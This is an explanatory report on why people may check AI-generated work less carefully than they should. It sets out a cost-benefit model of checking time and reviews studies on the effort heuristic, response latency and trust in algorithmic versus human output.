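# Why people under-check work that AI produces in seconds

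## What it means to check AI output, and how much checking pays

A consultant asks an AI system for a two-page client memo and gets it 20 seconds later. Checking it would take her about 20 minutes, because she would have to open the reports it cites, redo the arithmetic and look up whether the tax rule in its third paragraph is still in force. She can do all of that, do only some of it, or send the memo unchecked. Anyone who uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or code on request, faces the same choice with every output.

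The effort-matching hypothesis is that people check an output in proportion to the work they think went into making it. They would glance at a memo that AI wrote in 20 seconds but carefully read one that took a colleague all afternoon. If people do behave this way, they are making a mistake, because a wrong tax rule costs the client the same amount however long the memo took to write. But the hypothesis is unsettled, and competing hypotheses predict much of the same behaviour. Testing it requires a definition of checking and a benchmark for how much checking a careful person would do.

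In real work, too, checking AI output takes much longer than producing it. On a core set of professional tasks from OpenAI's GDPval, a human expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it, while GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that someone who reviews every draft can therefore finish the work at most 3.6 times faster than by hand, and that an instant draft would raise that limit only to 3.7. Checking takes up nearly all the remaining time, so people are strongly tempted to cut it short.

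### Skepticism, verification and reliance

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes skepticism, verification and reliance, which research on this subject often conflates. Skepticism is recognising that an output may be wrong. Verification, or checking, is comparing the output with something independent of it, such as a source, a test or one's own working, before using it. Reliance is acting on the output, and overreliance is acting on a wrong output that one should have rejected.

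The consultant can have any of these without the others. She may doubt the memo and send it anyway. She may discard it because the tone is off, without verifying anything. She may also open a cited report, compare the figures and miss that the memo's figure comes from the wrong year, which is why Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) lists cross-referencing outside sources, asking an expert and looking up the references as typical attempts. Rereading the memo attentively is not on the list, and it counts as verification here only if she compares the memo with something else.

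Skepticism about AI output is common. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 13% always. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) instead recorded what users of several chatbots did with the references in the answers. On every system, people hovered over or clicked them less than 25% of the time, and for ChatGPT the click rate was about 12%. Satisfaction was still high. These findings are compatible, since a person who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say that she sometimes checks. But survey answers and user satisfaction are a poor guide to whether anyone checked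 a given output.

Agreement with the AI is no better as a measure of checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong, and logged every link click and web search. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw how uncertain the AI was, displayed in one of three ways. A diagram that gave each step of the reasoning an uncertainty score reduced the share of answers on which people clicked a link, from 56% to 32%, but agreement was 67% in both groups. Colouring uncertain words red raised agreement from 67% to 73%, with no significant change in clicks or searches. A researcher who recorded only agreement would have missed the drop in clicks and might have mistaken the rise in agreement for a drop in checking.

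The gap between trying to check and succeeding is just as wide. In the same experiment, accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, however much people looked things up. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a starker example from a dataset of chest X-ray readings. One clinician working alone fully matched the experts' labels on 45% of 38 cases. The AI alone did so on 37%, and the clinician with the AI on 40%. By fitting their model to these numbers, Huang et al. infer that checking took up about nine-tenths of the clinician's time with the AI but caught only about 9% of its errors. Judged by time alone, the clinician would have seemed diligent. The example is meant to illustrate how to fit the model, however, and one clinician's results can't establish a general pattern.

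Most of the evidence concerns reliance, the last step in this chain. Blanchard and colleagues tabulated 18 studies of people using fallible AI advice. They mark all 18 as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. A study that reports only how often people followed wrong advice doesn't show whether they checked and missed the error or never checked, so it can't directly test effort matching, which is a claim about checking.

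### The value of a check

How long should the consultant spend? Write p for the probability that the memo contains an error that matters, L for the stakes (the loss if an undetected error is acted on) and w for the value of a minute of her time. Let d(t) be the chance that t minutes of checking find an error that is there. The net value of the check is then

p·L·d(t) − w·t, with d(t) = 1 − exp(−kt).

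The first term is the loss she can expect to avoid, and the second is the cost of checking. The curve d(t) rises steeply at first and then flattens, and k determines how steeply it rises. When k is 0.1 per minute, an error takes ten minutes to find on average. Lijo takes the same curve from the theory of search that B. O. Koopman wrote for the US Navy in 1946. In that theory, a lookout who scans steadily without learning more about where the target is has the same chance of spotting it in each further minute.

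After t minutes, one more minute of checking is worth p·L·k·exp(−kt). This value shrinks as t grows because she has probably already found any error. She should stop when it falls to w, the price of a minute, which gives a best checking time of ln(pLk/w)/k. If pLk is no greater than w, even the first minute costs at least as much as it returns, so the best time is zero.

Suppose that one memo in ten contains a serious error (p = 0.1), that k = 0.1, and that her time is worth $80 an hour, or $1.33 a minute. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

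| Loss from an undetected error | Best checking time | Chance the memo still goes out wrong | Net value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | none | 10% | $0 |
| $1,000 | about 20 minutes | 1.3% | about $60 |
| $10,000 | about 43 minutes | 0.13% | about $930 |

If a mistake in the memo would cost $100, the first minute of checking returns $1.00 and costs $1.33, so it is better to send the memo unread. Checking breaks even when the potential loss is $133, and each tenfold increase above that adds 23 minutes of worthwhile checking.

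By the same rule, a more reliable AI needs a shorter check. If only one memo in a hundred were wrong, the best check of a memo where an error would cost $10,000 would fall from 43 minutes to 20. The chance that an error remains after the check would stay at 0.13%, because an optimal checker stops at the same residual risk, w/(Lk), whatever the initial error rate. Lijo concludes that, as long as checking is still worthwhile, better models save a well-calibrated user time but don't reduce the errors left in her work.

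The exact number of minutes depends on the exponential detection curve, which real checking often doesn't follow. For example, checking a memo with nine figures ends once all nine have been looked up. Where only a complete check has any value, the best policy switches from no checking to a full check at some level of stakes. But for any detection curve, a higher p or a higher L never justifies less checking.

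### Where production time enters

The formula does not include the 20 seconds the AI took to write the memo, though they do matter when deciding whether to use the AI at all. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using when checking its output takes much less work than producing it by hand, as in pulling fields out of documents, and not worth using when checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. But that comparison uses the time a human would need to produce the work, and the decision to use the AI has already been made once the memo is on the screen. After that, production time can affect the right amount of checking only by changing the quantities in the formula.

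The time an AI takes might be evidence of whether its output is right. If slower outputs were more often right, a quick one would deserve a longer look. The closest evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the length of their reasoning roughly tracks the time taken. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that allowing a model more computation raises its accuracy on average, although models sometimes reach a right answer and then reason their way out of it. Among attempts at the same question, the relation tends to reverse. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared ten models on mathematics and science problems and found that shorter attempts were more often correct. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) looked at problems from a competition mathematics test that drew both right and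 wrong answers, and found that longer responses were more likely to be wrong in 72% of them. The pattern also varies by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that unusual length was a strong sign of failure in some models and almost no sign in another. None of these studies concerns client memos, but they suggest that knowing only that the AI took 20 seconds tells a user very little about whether the result is right.

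Fast production also makes a faulty output cheap to replace. When the consultant finds an error, she avoids the loss L but has to repair the memo, so she saves L minus the cost of the repair. If rewriting the memo by hand would take her three hours, the repair costs $240 and the best checking time for a $1,000 memo drops to about 17 minutes. If the AI can supply a sound replacement for almost nothing, the best time rises back to 20 minutes. Speed is therefore a reason to check slightly more in this case. It is a reason to check less only when she would notice the fault in time anyway and could simply generate another version, as with a decorative picture for a slide, where L is small to begin with.

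The third route is volume, and it probably matters most. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models checking effort as proportional to the size of the output, because a reader has to inspect at least some fraction of it however fast it was produced. Automated tests can break this link, which is one reason checking code with a good test suite differs from checking a strategy paper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the idea to a whole economy, in which the cost of producing falls with the price of computing while the cost of verifying stays tied to human time.

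In the formula, more output raises w, because time spent checking one memo is unavailable for the others. If the consultant has an hour for checking and three memos with $1,000 at stake in each, she can give each the full 20 minutes. With six, she has ten minutes for each, and the chance that a given memo goes out wrong rises from 1.4% to 3.7%. If three of the six have $10,000 at stake in each, she does best to spend the whole hour on those three and send the others unchecked. An observer who saw only the unchecked memos would call her careless. Heavy AI use can therefore reduce checking per output even without effort matching.

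### When checking too little is a mistake, and when it is someone else's problem

If the consultant herself bears the whole loss, she checks too little only when she misjudges the error rate, the stakes, or her own ability to find errors. Suppose she believes that one $10,000 memo in a hundred is faulty when the truth is one in ten. She stops after 20 minutes instead of 43, which saves about $31 of her time but raises the expected loss from errors by $120, leaving her about $89 worse off. Being too suspicious costs her less. If she treats every memo as certain to contain an error, she checks for 23 minutes longer than she should and ends up only about $19 worse off.

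Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects AI reviewers, each of which could look up any of nine figures in a financial brief. The drafts were wrong 30% of the time. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewers made an average of seven fewer lookups than when it gave the true rate, and they passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Their instructions specified the costs of checking and of error, so the result shows that the arithmetic works as described, but it isn't evidence about people.

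A user needs to check many outputs before she has good grounds to stop checking. For the $1,000 memo, skipping the check is worthwhile only if fewer than 1.3% of memos are faulty. By the rule that Lijo applies, she would have to check about 225 memos of the same kind and find no faults to be 95% confident of that. A user who decides "it's usually fine" after a dozen good experiences has far too little evidence to skip the check.

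But the person who decides how much to check often doesn't pay the full cost of the errors. Suppose a wrong tax rule does $10,000 of damage, of which the consultant bears $1,000 and her client $9,000. Checking for 20 minutes is best for her alone, while 43 minutes is best for the two of them together. If she bears only $100, it is best for her not to check at all, even if she judges everything correctly.

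Huang and colleagues build this divergence into a model of a worker and an institution. The worker weighs her effort against her own rewards when choosing whether to hand a task to the AI and how hard to verify the result, but the institution has more at stake in the outcome. Workers who are poor at detecting errors can rationally hand over work and verify little or none of it, leaving the institution with worse results than before it had the AI. A more accurate AI can make the problem more widespread, because workers who used to do the task better themselves start handing it over. These results don't depend on workers being biased, but if workers also overestimate the AI, the damage spreads further. Catalini and colleagues make a similar argument about firms, which keep the gains from unverified AI output and pass much of the risk to others.

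The textbook remedy is to penalize employees for passing faulty work. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that an employee's incentive to verify matches society's when the expected penalty for passing a faulty output equals the damage it does to others. If audits catch one faulty memo in five, the penalty for $9,000 of damage has to be $45,000. Few employees could pay that, and the theorem assumes that the employer can collect it and that the employee is risk-neutral. Still, it makes clear that a warning about AI errors corrects the beliefs of someone who misjudges p, but gives no new reason to check to someone who already judges p correctly and does not bear the loss.

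The same distinction makes experiments harder to interpret. A participant paid a flat fee loses nothing by accepting a wrong answer, so quickly clicking "accept" may be sensible. In a well-known experiment, consultants with AI finished faster and were wrong more often. Lijo argues that they may have trusted the AI too much or had too little at stake, and that the published data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

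### Three hypotheses and what each predicts

People give different reasons for checking AI output or not checking it. One respondent in Kelley and colleagues' study checks because "I do not want to send something wrong out to a client". Another wrote, "I don't check the results because I'm using AI to be quick". The second answer could mean that checking takes too long, or that output produced so quickly does not merit time spent checking it, and the respondent may not know which.

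Three hypotheses cover these possibilities. The first, effort matching, is that people check output more when more work seems to have gone into it. The second is that they check more when the stakes are higher. The third, which also has a basis in cost-benefit experiments on overreliance, is that they check less when finding out whether the output is right takes more time and mental effort. The hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes a single thing about a memo.

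| What changes | Checking follows perceived effort | Checking follows stakes | Checking follows its own cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production time: 20 seconds or three hours | More checking of the three-hour memo | No change | No change |
| Stakes: an internal note or a client's tax filing | No change | More checking of the filing | No change |
| Checking cost: sources linked or left for the reader to find | No change | No change | More checking when the sources are linked |

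More than one hypothesis can be partly true. The user in the formula responds to the stakes and to how much work checking takes, so people who respond to both would be acting sensibly. Only the first row of the table isolates effort matching, and only if participants know the error rate, since they may otherwise take production time as a clue to it. The work needed to replace the memo and the number of other outputs waiting must also stay fixed.

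The effort heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's quality by the work that went into it. People who use it would think worse of the 20-second memo, and expecting more errors would give them reason to check it more. Effort matching predicts that they check it less, so evidence for the heuristic doesn't support effort matching and could count against it.

People may also weigh checking time against production time, so that a 20-minute check feels absurd after a 20-second wait but reasonable after a three-hour one. That would produce the effect in the first row, but the effect should fade as the check gets shorter, because a check of a few seconds is no burden after either wait. An experiment that varied both production time and checking time could detect this.

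How an experiment measures checking matters as much as what it varies. If linked sources let the consultant find errors twice as fast, the optimal time for her to spend checking a $1,000 memo falls from 20 minutes to 14, while her chance of catching an error rises from 87% to 93%. A study that counted minutes would record this as less checking. It is safer to measure whether people opened a source at all and whether they found the error.

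Such clean comparisons are rare in everyday use. Longer outputs usually take longer to make and to check, and people may reserve their own slow work for the most important tasks. A log showing that people do little checking of quick AI drafts therefore fits all three hypotheses equally well.

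## How production time shapes judgements of quality

The consultant knows that the AI took 20 seconds to write her memo. Knowing this can change how carefully she checks the memo only by changing something else first, such as how good she thinks it is. For two decades, psychologists have studied how production time affects judgements of quality, usually by telling people how long something took to make and asking them to rate it. They have done much less research on what people do after rating it.

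### Poems, paintings and armour

Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt named the effort heuristic in a 2004 paper. They argued that quality is often hard to judge, so people judge a thing by the effort that went into it. In three experiments, they kept the objects the same and changed only how long participants were told each one had taken to make.

In one experiment, Kruger and colleagues told some readers that a poem had taken the poet 4 hours to write and told others that the same poem had taken 18. Readers rated how much they liked the poem and how good it was, and estimated what a poetry magazine would pay for it. Those told 18 hours gave higher ratings and higher estimates.

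In another experiment, people compared *12 Lines* with *Big Abstract*, both by the painter Deborah Kleven. One half heard that she had spent 4 hours on *12 Lines* and 26 on *Big Abstract*, while the other half heard the reverse. People preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought it had taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on the times about as much as novices did.

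The last experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armour. Participants heard that a blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on the final piece, and they saw it in either high or low resolution. The longer time raised its rating, and did so more when the resolution was low. So people seem to rely more on production time when quality is harder to see for themselves. A consultant who can't tell by reading whether a tax rule is still in force has a similar difficulty.

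These results have only partly replicated. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the poem and painting experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, using workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Only the painting result replicated. They then ran a revised poem experiment on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, and got mixed results. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an open-science database of replications, lists no other attempt.

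Perhaps only one of the two experiments replicated because people who saw the paintings had two production times to compare, while people who read the poem had only one and may not have known whether 4 hours is long for a poem. If so, the memo's 20 seconds would matter more to a consultant who has just read a colleague's draft that took all afternoon than to one who has only the memo. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so this is a guess.

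People don't always believe that effort makes things good. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, led some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. The conclusions participants drew from the artist's effort depended on which idea they had in mind. Someone who thinks good art takes talent may not see quick work as a sign of poor quality.

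### The problem of direction

The effort heuristic is a reason to check AI output more, because the consultant would expect more errors in a memo written in 20 seconds. If she raised her estimate of the error rate from 10% to 20% and the other numbers stayed as before, the best checking time for a memo with $1,000 at stake would rise from 20 minutes to 27.

The heuristic alone therefore doesn't explain why people under-check fast output. They may think poorly of the output and discard it, or use it anyway because little depends on it. They may feel that something made in seconds doesn't deserve 20 minutes of their time, which is effort matching. Or they may interpret speed differently when it comes from a machine, and take a quick answer as a sign that the task was easy for the machine. If that belief halved the consultant's estimate of the error rate to 5%, her best checking time would fall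 to 13 minutes.

From the outside, the last possibility would look just like effort matching, but telling people the true error rate should weaken it.

### Slow colleagues and slow algorithms

The best evidence that people interpret a machine's speed differently from a person's comes from *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020), which reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In two of them, participants imagined working in university admissions or in sales and had to forecast students' success or product sales. Each participant received six forecasts, all from a colleague or all from an algorithm called StatCast. Three arrived "immediately" and three "after a long pause", with some variation in the wording.

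Participants thought slow forecasts were more accurate than quick ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when they came from an algorithm. Their willingness to use the forecasts followed the same pattern. The effects on rated accuracy were all small, and smallest for the algorithm.

A further study repeated the sales task with 486 people and asked them how much effort each forecast had taken. These are the average accuracy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

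| Source of the forecast | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Participants rated the colleague a point and a half lower when the response was quick rather than delayed, but rated the algorithm only about a fifth of a point higher. The rating question mentioned the quick or delayed response, which may have led participants to consider speed, although Efendić and colleagues found similar effects without that wording.

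The paper attributes the reversal to how hard people think the task is. In the same study, 81% said forecasting sales is difficult for a human, and 79% said it is easy for an algorithm. Participants believed that slow forecasts had taken more effort, whoever made them. Greater perceived effort was associated with higher accuracy ratings for a colleague's forecasts, but was unrelated to accuracy ratings for the algorithm's.

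Effort explains why people trust a slow colleague, but not why they distrust a slow algorithm. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug in the software, but did not test this.

Two experiments with 100 people each tested the effect of difficulty directly. Participants heard that a forecast was easy, because nine or ten pieces of information were available, or very difficult, because there were only one or two. They rated slow answers as more accurate when the forecast was difficult. When it was easy, they rated slow answers as less accurate in one experiment and no differently from fast ones in the other.

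Efendić and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a forecast matters more than whether a human or a machine makes it, but their data only partly support this. Difficulty did change how people interpreted a delay. In both experiments, however, participants still rated a slow colleague more highly than a quick one, while the algorithm's speed made no significant difference to its ratings.

In a supplementary study, however, Efendić and colleagues described the forecaster as having average expertise, and participants rated slow forecasts as more accurate whether they came from a human or an algorithm. People evidently don't distrust slow algorithms in every setting.

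### Relying on quick answers for money

Efendić and colleagues also studied how people choose forecasts, rather than just rate them, when money is at stake. They used real forecasts of matches in the second tier of English football from the website FiveThirtyEight. Each of 200 participants saw 12 forecasts with a response time beside each one. The times were about 1 to 3 seconds for quick forecasts and about 11 to 13 for slow ones. Participants then chose three forecasts as their own and earned an extra 5 pence for each one that proved right.

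Participants chose the quick forecast in 381 of 600 choices (63.5%), compared with about half expected if speed had made no difference. The share was 68% among Americans and 59% among British participants, who knew the league better. As with the blurred armour, people who knew less seem to have relied more on production time.

The preference for quick forecasts shows that faster production can increase reliance, which would lead to under-checking. But participants could gain at most 15 pence, and they had to rely on three of the 12 forecasts, so anyone who distrusted all of them could not show it.

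Experience may strengthen the effect. In another football study, 236 people saw either only quick forecasts or only slow ones. On a seven-point quality scale, the quick forecasts were rated 0.44 points higher than the slow ones at the first match and 0.78 points higher at the twelfth. The gap grew mostly because ratings of the slow forecasts fell, while ratings of the quick ones stayed about the same, so the participants seem mainly to have learned to dislike delay.

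### Waiting for a chatbot

The algorithm in these studies was a forecasting tool that returned a number. People who wait for a chatbot to write something seem to react differently. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to do three short tasks with an AI assistant. Some participants created things, such as a slogan or the missing middle of an article. Others gave advice, for example to a friend considering becoming a full-time artist.

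Every participant used GPT-4o, but the first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The rest of the text came at the same speed for everyone. Each person experienced only one of the delays, and nobody saw a message explaining the wait.

Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the replies as less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 versus 6.44). The 20-second group's usefulness ratings did not differ significantly from either group's. All the scores were high, and the differences were about a third of a point or less.

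Trust in the information did not change with the delay, nor did the number of prompts people wrote or how often they copied the assistant's text. This makes it hard to argue that waiting affected how they used the output. The participants also had nothing to lose from a poor answer, and Tan and colleagues point out that people with deadlines may be less patient.

Participants interpreted the delay differently, and the same 20-second wait could suggest either careful work or a fault. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 said that the AI seemed to be thinking or processing, and 63 said that the wait made little or no difference. About one in seven wondered whether something was wrong with the system or their connection, mostly after the longest waits.

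### Whether difficulty reconciles the findings

Perceived difficulty could reconcile the two papers. People may take a slow forecast as a sign of malfunction because they think forecasting is easy for a computer, but take a slow reply as a sign of proper work when they think the task is hard for one, such as writing a good slogan or weighing up a job offer. This matches what Efendić and colleagues found when they varied difficulty themselves.

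But Tan and colleagues did not ask how hard the tasks were for the AI, and delay had much the same effect on creative work as on advice. The two sets of experiments also differed in ways unrelated to difficulty. Most of Efendić's participants read about quick and slow answers side by side, while Tan's sat through a single delay. Chatbots had become familiar by the time of the later experiment.

The two papers may not conflict, because they measured different things. Efendić and colleagues asked mainly about accuracy. Tan and colleagues found differences in thoughtfulness and usefulness but not in trust, their closest rating to accuracy. A person can find a quick answer shallow and still believe it is correct. The belief that it is correct is what matters for deciding how long to check, since a shallow memo with no mistakes needs no correcting.

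In a master's thesis, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, Lavnikevich (2026) tested the difficulty explanation directly. In the text version, 36 people saw 100 questions with AI answers and decided whether they believed each answer, which appeared after either 0.4 or 6 seconds. Half the answers were wrong, and participants knew this, so they had no reason to use the delays to guess the overall error rate.

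As predicted, people believed quick answers to simple questions more often than slow ones (62% against 60%), and slow answers to complex questions more often than quick ones (69% against 67%). But the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance. It did not recur in a spoken version with 34 people, who tended to believe quick answers more often whether the question was simple or complex.

Lavnikevich then found a clearer pattern among the answers that divided opinion, which 56% to 77% of people believed. Delay lowered belief in answers to simple questions from 70% to 61% and raised it for complex ones from 64% to 70%. This again suggests that people turn to timing when they can't judge the content. However, Lavnikevich chose this comparison after the main test had failed, and the study had few participants, so the result still needs to be confirmed.

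Difficulty is therefore a plausible explanation with only modest support. It also doesn't predict how the consultant will judge a client memo, because the memo involves both easy and hard tasks. She may think that adding up figures is easy for an AI and that judging how a tax rule applies is hard. If so, she could be reassured about the arithmetic but worried about the law because the AI took only 20 seconds.

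### What an AI label implies about effort

People often know that an AI did the work but not how long it took. Knowing that an AI did it is enough to change how much effort they think went into it. Magni, Park and Chao (2023) ran four experiments in which they attributed the same or comparable works to a human or to an AI. They were writing about image and text generators from before the spread of today's chatbots.

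In the three experiments that measured or varied effort, people thought less effort had gone into AI work, or rated a work as less creative when told it had taken less time. The AI label itself lowered creativity ratings for paintings in an Aboriginal Australian style, but not for advertising posters or business ideas.

One of the painting experiments, with 808 people, varied the maker and the stated production time separately. Calling the maker human added 0.43 points to a painting's creativity rating on a five-point scale. Stating a longer production time added only 0.10, about the same for AI as for human painters, so people don't always rate AI work lower for taking longer. They rated paintings described as quick human work above those described as slow AI work, so time isn't the main reason people prefer human art.

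More recent work confirms that the label strongly affects perceived effort but only weakly affects judged quality. *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,641 people read news, travel descriptions, health posts or jokes. Humans had written all the texts, but labels credited them to a human, a human with AI assistance, or an AI. Readers thought less effort had gone into the texts with AI labels and were less satisfied with them, but did not find them less original, less trustworthy or worse presented.

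In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two AI-written stories of about 200 words and credited it to a human author, an AI or nobody. Readers guessed that a human had spent 148 minutes on the story and an AI 6 minutes, yet average ratings of creativity, enjoyment and originality did not differ reliably. Even the 6-minute guess was much too long, since a chatbot produces 200 words in seconds. Effort matching depends on how much work people think went into an output, and they may not know how little time it took.

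Readers who guessed that a story took longer to write enjoyed it more, and this was also true among those who thought an AI had written it. Todasco and Cesare take this as support for the effort heuristic. But they did not vary the writing time, so people who liked a story may have assumed that it took longer to write.

Signs of effort may improve opinions of AI work. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 70 university students about creative work and cues such as videos of the process and records of the time spent. These cues improved the students' views of AI-generated work too, although 73% were willing to pay more for work by humans. The survey is small and concerns authenticity and value, which matter more for artwork than for a tax memo.

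These studies weaken the idea that people take low effort in an AI text as a sign of inaccuracy. Readers of news and health posts thought less effort had gone into content labelled as AI, but trusted it just as much. If they judge work documents the same way, low perceived effort gives them little extra reason to check. This removes one objection to effort matching but is not evidence for it.

### Visible thinking

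Many current chatbots show a panel of text labelled as thinking while the user waits, which presents the delay as time spent working. In a reasoning model, the text may be some of the intermediate steps or a summary of them. Other systems show statements of intent, such as a promise to be supportive.

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested this with 234 people who asked a chatbot for help with a habit or a difficult feeling. Before the advice appeared, one group saw a 5-second panel about the chatbot's aims that emphasised expert knowledge, another saw one that emphasised emotional support, and a control group saw no panel. Each panel was a sentence or two long and contained no reasoning about the problem. The researchers used the same prompt to generate the advice for all three groups.

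Participants who saw the expertise panel rated the chatbot 72 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 62 in the control group. Only one of the four questions behind that score was about trust, and the rest were about whether the chatbot understood the user. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly. One participant felt that the chatbot had used the time to work on the problem and reach a "logical answer". Another was irritated that it took too long.

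The panel's wording mattered as well as the wait. Both panels lasted 5 seconds, but the chatbot with the emotional panel scored 49 out of 100 for emotional responsiveness, while the one with the expertise panel scored 39. Since the control group had neither the text nor the wait, Cox and colleagues can't say how much a 5-second wait without text would have changed the scores. Designers can also add waits for other reasons, such as giving users time to think, and those waits may affect users quite differently from ones meant to show the machine's effort.

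Visible reasoning could help people check an answer by giving them steps to inspect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether users noticed errors in such reasoning. People's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and those who agreed and trusted more caught fewer errors. People often reported trusting the model when they had missed a flaw in its steps. The correlation can't show whether agreement made them read less carefully or missing the flaw led them to agree. The experiment tested the content of the reasoning, not the time it took, so it provides little evidence about whether a longer wait would change how carefully people check.

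### From judging to checking

A rating of quality doesn't show whether someone checked the work. The consultant may trust the figures in a quick memo she finds shallow or, if the client is important, look up every figure in one she thinks is excellent. None of these experiments measured whether production time affected how often people compared an output with an independent source.

Some of these studies tried to exclude checking. For the football study with bonuses, Efendić and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who averaged more than 10 seconds per forecast, because such people might have been looking up the teams. They dropped the rule when they found that it would remove 98 people, about half the sample. Looking up the teams would have contaminated their results, but it is the behaviour that a study of effort matching would measure.

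In a closer test of checking, researchers asked 200 people how likely they would be to disregard an algorithm's forecast and consult a colleague instead. The average answer was 3.90 out of 7 after a slow forecast and 3.48 after a quick one. A separate group of 50, who were told nothing about timing, averaged 3.54. Slow forecasts therefore seem to have made people more inclined to consult a colleague, while quick ones did not make them noticeably less inclined. However, the question was about replacing the forecast with a colleague's rather than comparing the two, and it recorded only what people said they would do.

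Tan and colleagues logged prompts, edits, regenerated answers, copying, pasting and new chats, but these logs don't show whether a person verified anything. Someone who copies a paragraph may be about to submit it or to search for its source. A few participants said they had adapted to the delays, for example by putting more into each prompt or double-checking the answers, and these changes appeared mainly with the longer waits. Effort matching predicts changes in this direction, but the evidence is only a handful of comments, and some of these people changed their habits simply because they found waiting annoying.

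Lavnikevich measured how long people looked at an answer before deciding whether to believe it. In the text version, they took about 0.15 seconds longer after the six-second delay for simple questions and 0.25 seconds longer for complex ones. This is also the direction effort matching predicts, and the participants knew the overall error rate. But the difference is only 2% to 3%, and it may only reflect their attention drifting during the wait. They had 13 seconds per answer and were told not to use outside sources, so they could spend the extra time only on reading and thinking. Their accuracy differed by no more than 1 or 2 percentage points between the short and long delays.

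## Whether people match their checking to the work that went in

If people check quick work less because it was quick, the 20 seconds the AI spent writing the memo must somehow affect whether the consultant spends 20 minutes checking it. Twenty minutes might seem too long to check something written in 20 seconds. She might feel that the AI has already done the important part, or feel less responsible for text she did not write. A colleague who receives the memo might decide that it deserves no more care than she gave it. Researchers have studied all of these ideas, but mostly in settings where nobody was checking anything.

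### A long check of a short job

The consultant may judge a check by how long it takes compared with the time spent producing the work. A 20-minute check is 60 times as long as the AI took to write the memo, but only about 2% of the two working days a colleague might spend on a report.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this kind of judgement among shoppers in 1981. They asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator for $140 in total, then asked whether they would drive 20 minutes to another branch to save $5 on the calculator. When the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, 68% said yes, but only 29% did when the prices were swapped. The drive and the saving were the same, but $5 looked smaller beside the higher price. *Relative thinking in consumer choice between differentiated goods and services* traces the idea to the economist Richard Thaler, who suggested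 in 1980 that people would work harder to save $5 on a $25 radio than on a $500 television.

The economist Ofer Azar asked US consumers how much they would need to save to justify spending an extra 20 minutes. The average answer was $3.75 for a $10 pen and $277.83 for a $30,000 car, according to Americans for BGU's *Dollars and Sense*. Someone who put a fixed price on her time would have given the same answer for both. But the car cost 3,000 times as much as the pen and the required saving was only 74 times as large, so people seem to consider both the absolute saving and the relative one.

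Azar and Voslinsky point out in *Examining relative thinking in mixed compensation schemes* that most of this evidence comes from imaginary shopping trips. Azar had earlier found no relative thinking among people who earned a fixed payment plus a payment for performance. When he and Voslinsky repeated the main features of that study, they did find it.

Checking also differs from shopping because a shopper compares a saving with a price, both in money, whereas the consultant would be comparing two amounts of time, and the 20 seconds were not hers. In *Mental accounting and decision making*, Duxbury, Keasey and colleagues (2005) tested whether relative thinking still occurs when time replaces money. They asked business students to imagine two consecutive train journeys. Some students could get a refund on the first journey by waiting for a later train, and wrote down how long they would wait.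 Others could take an express train for the first journey, and wrote down how much extra they would pay. The refund was either a sixth or a third of the first journey's fare, and the time saved was either a sixth or a third of its duration.

| Choice | Average answer when the saving was a sixth | Average answer when the saving was a third |
|---|---|---|
| Wait to save £5 | 23 minutes | 24 minutes |
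| Wait to save £10 | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Pay to save 20 minutes | £4.36 | £3.72 |
| Pay to save 40 minutes | £6.15 | £5.77 |

Relative thinkers should give higher answers in the last column. The students clearly did so only when they were waiting to save £10. When they paid to save time, their answers were slightly lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, with a yes-or-no question and a wider gap between the relative savings, also found no effect.

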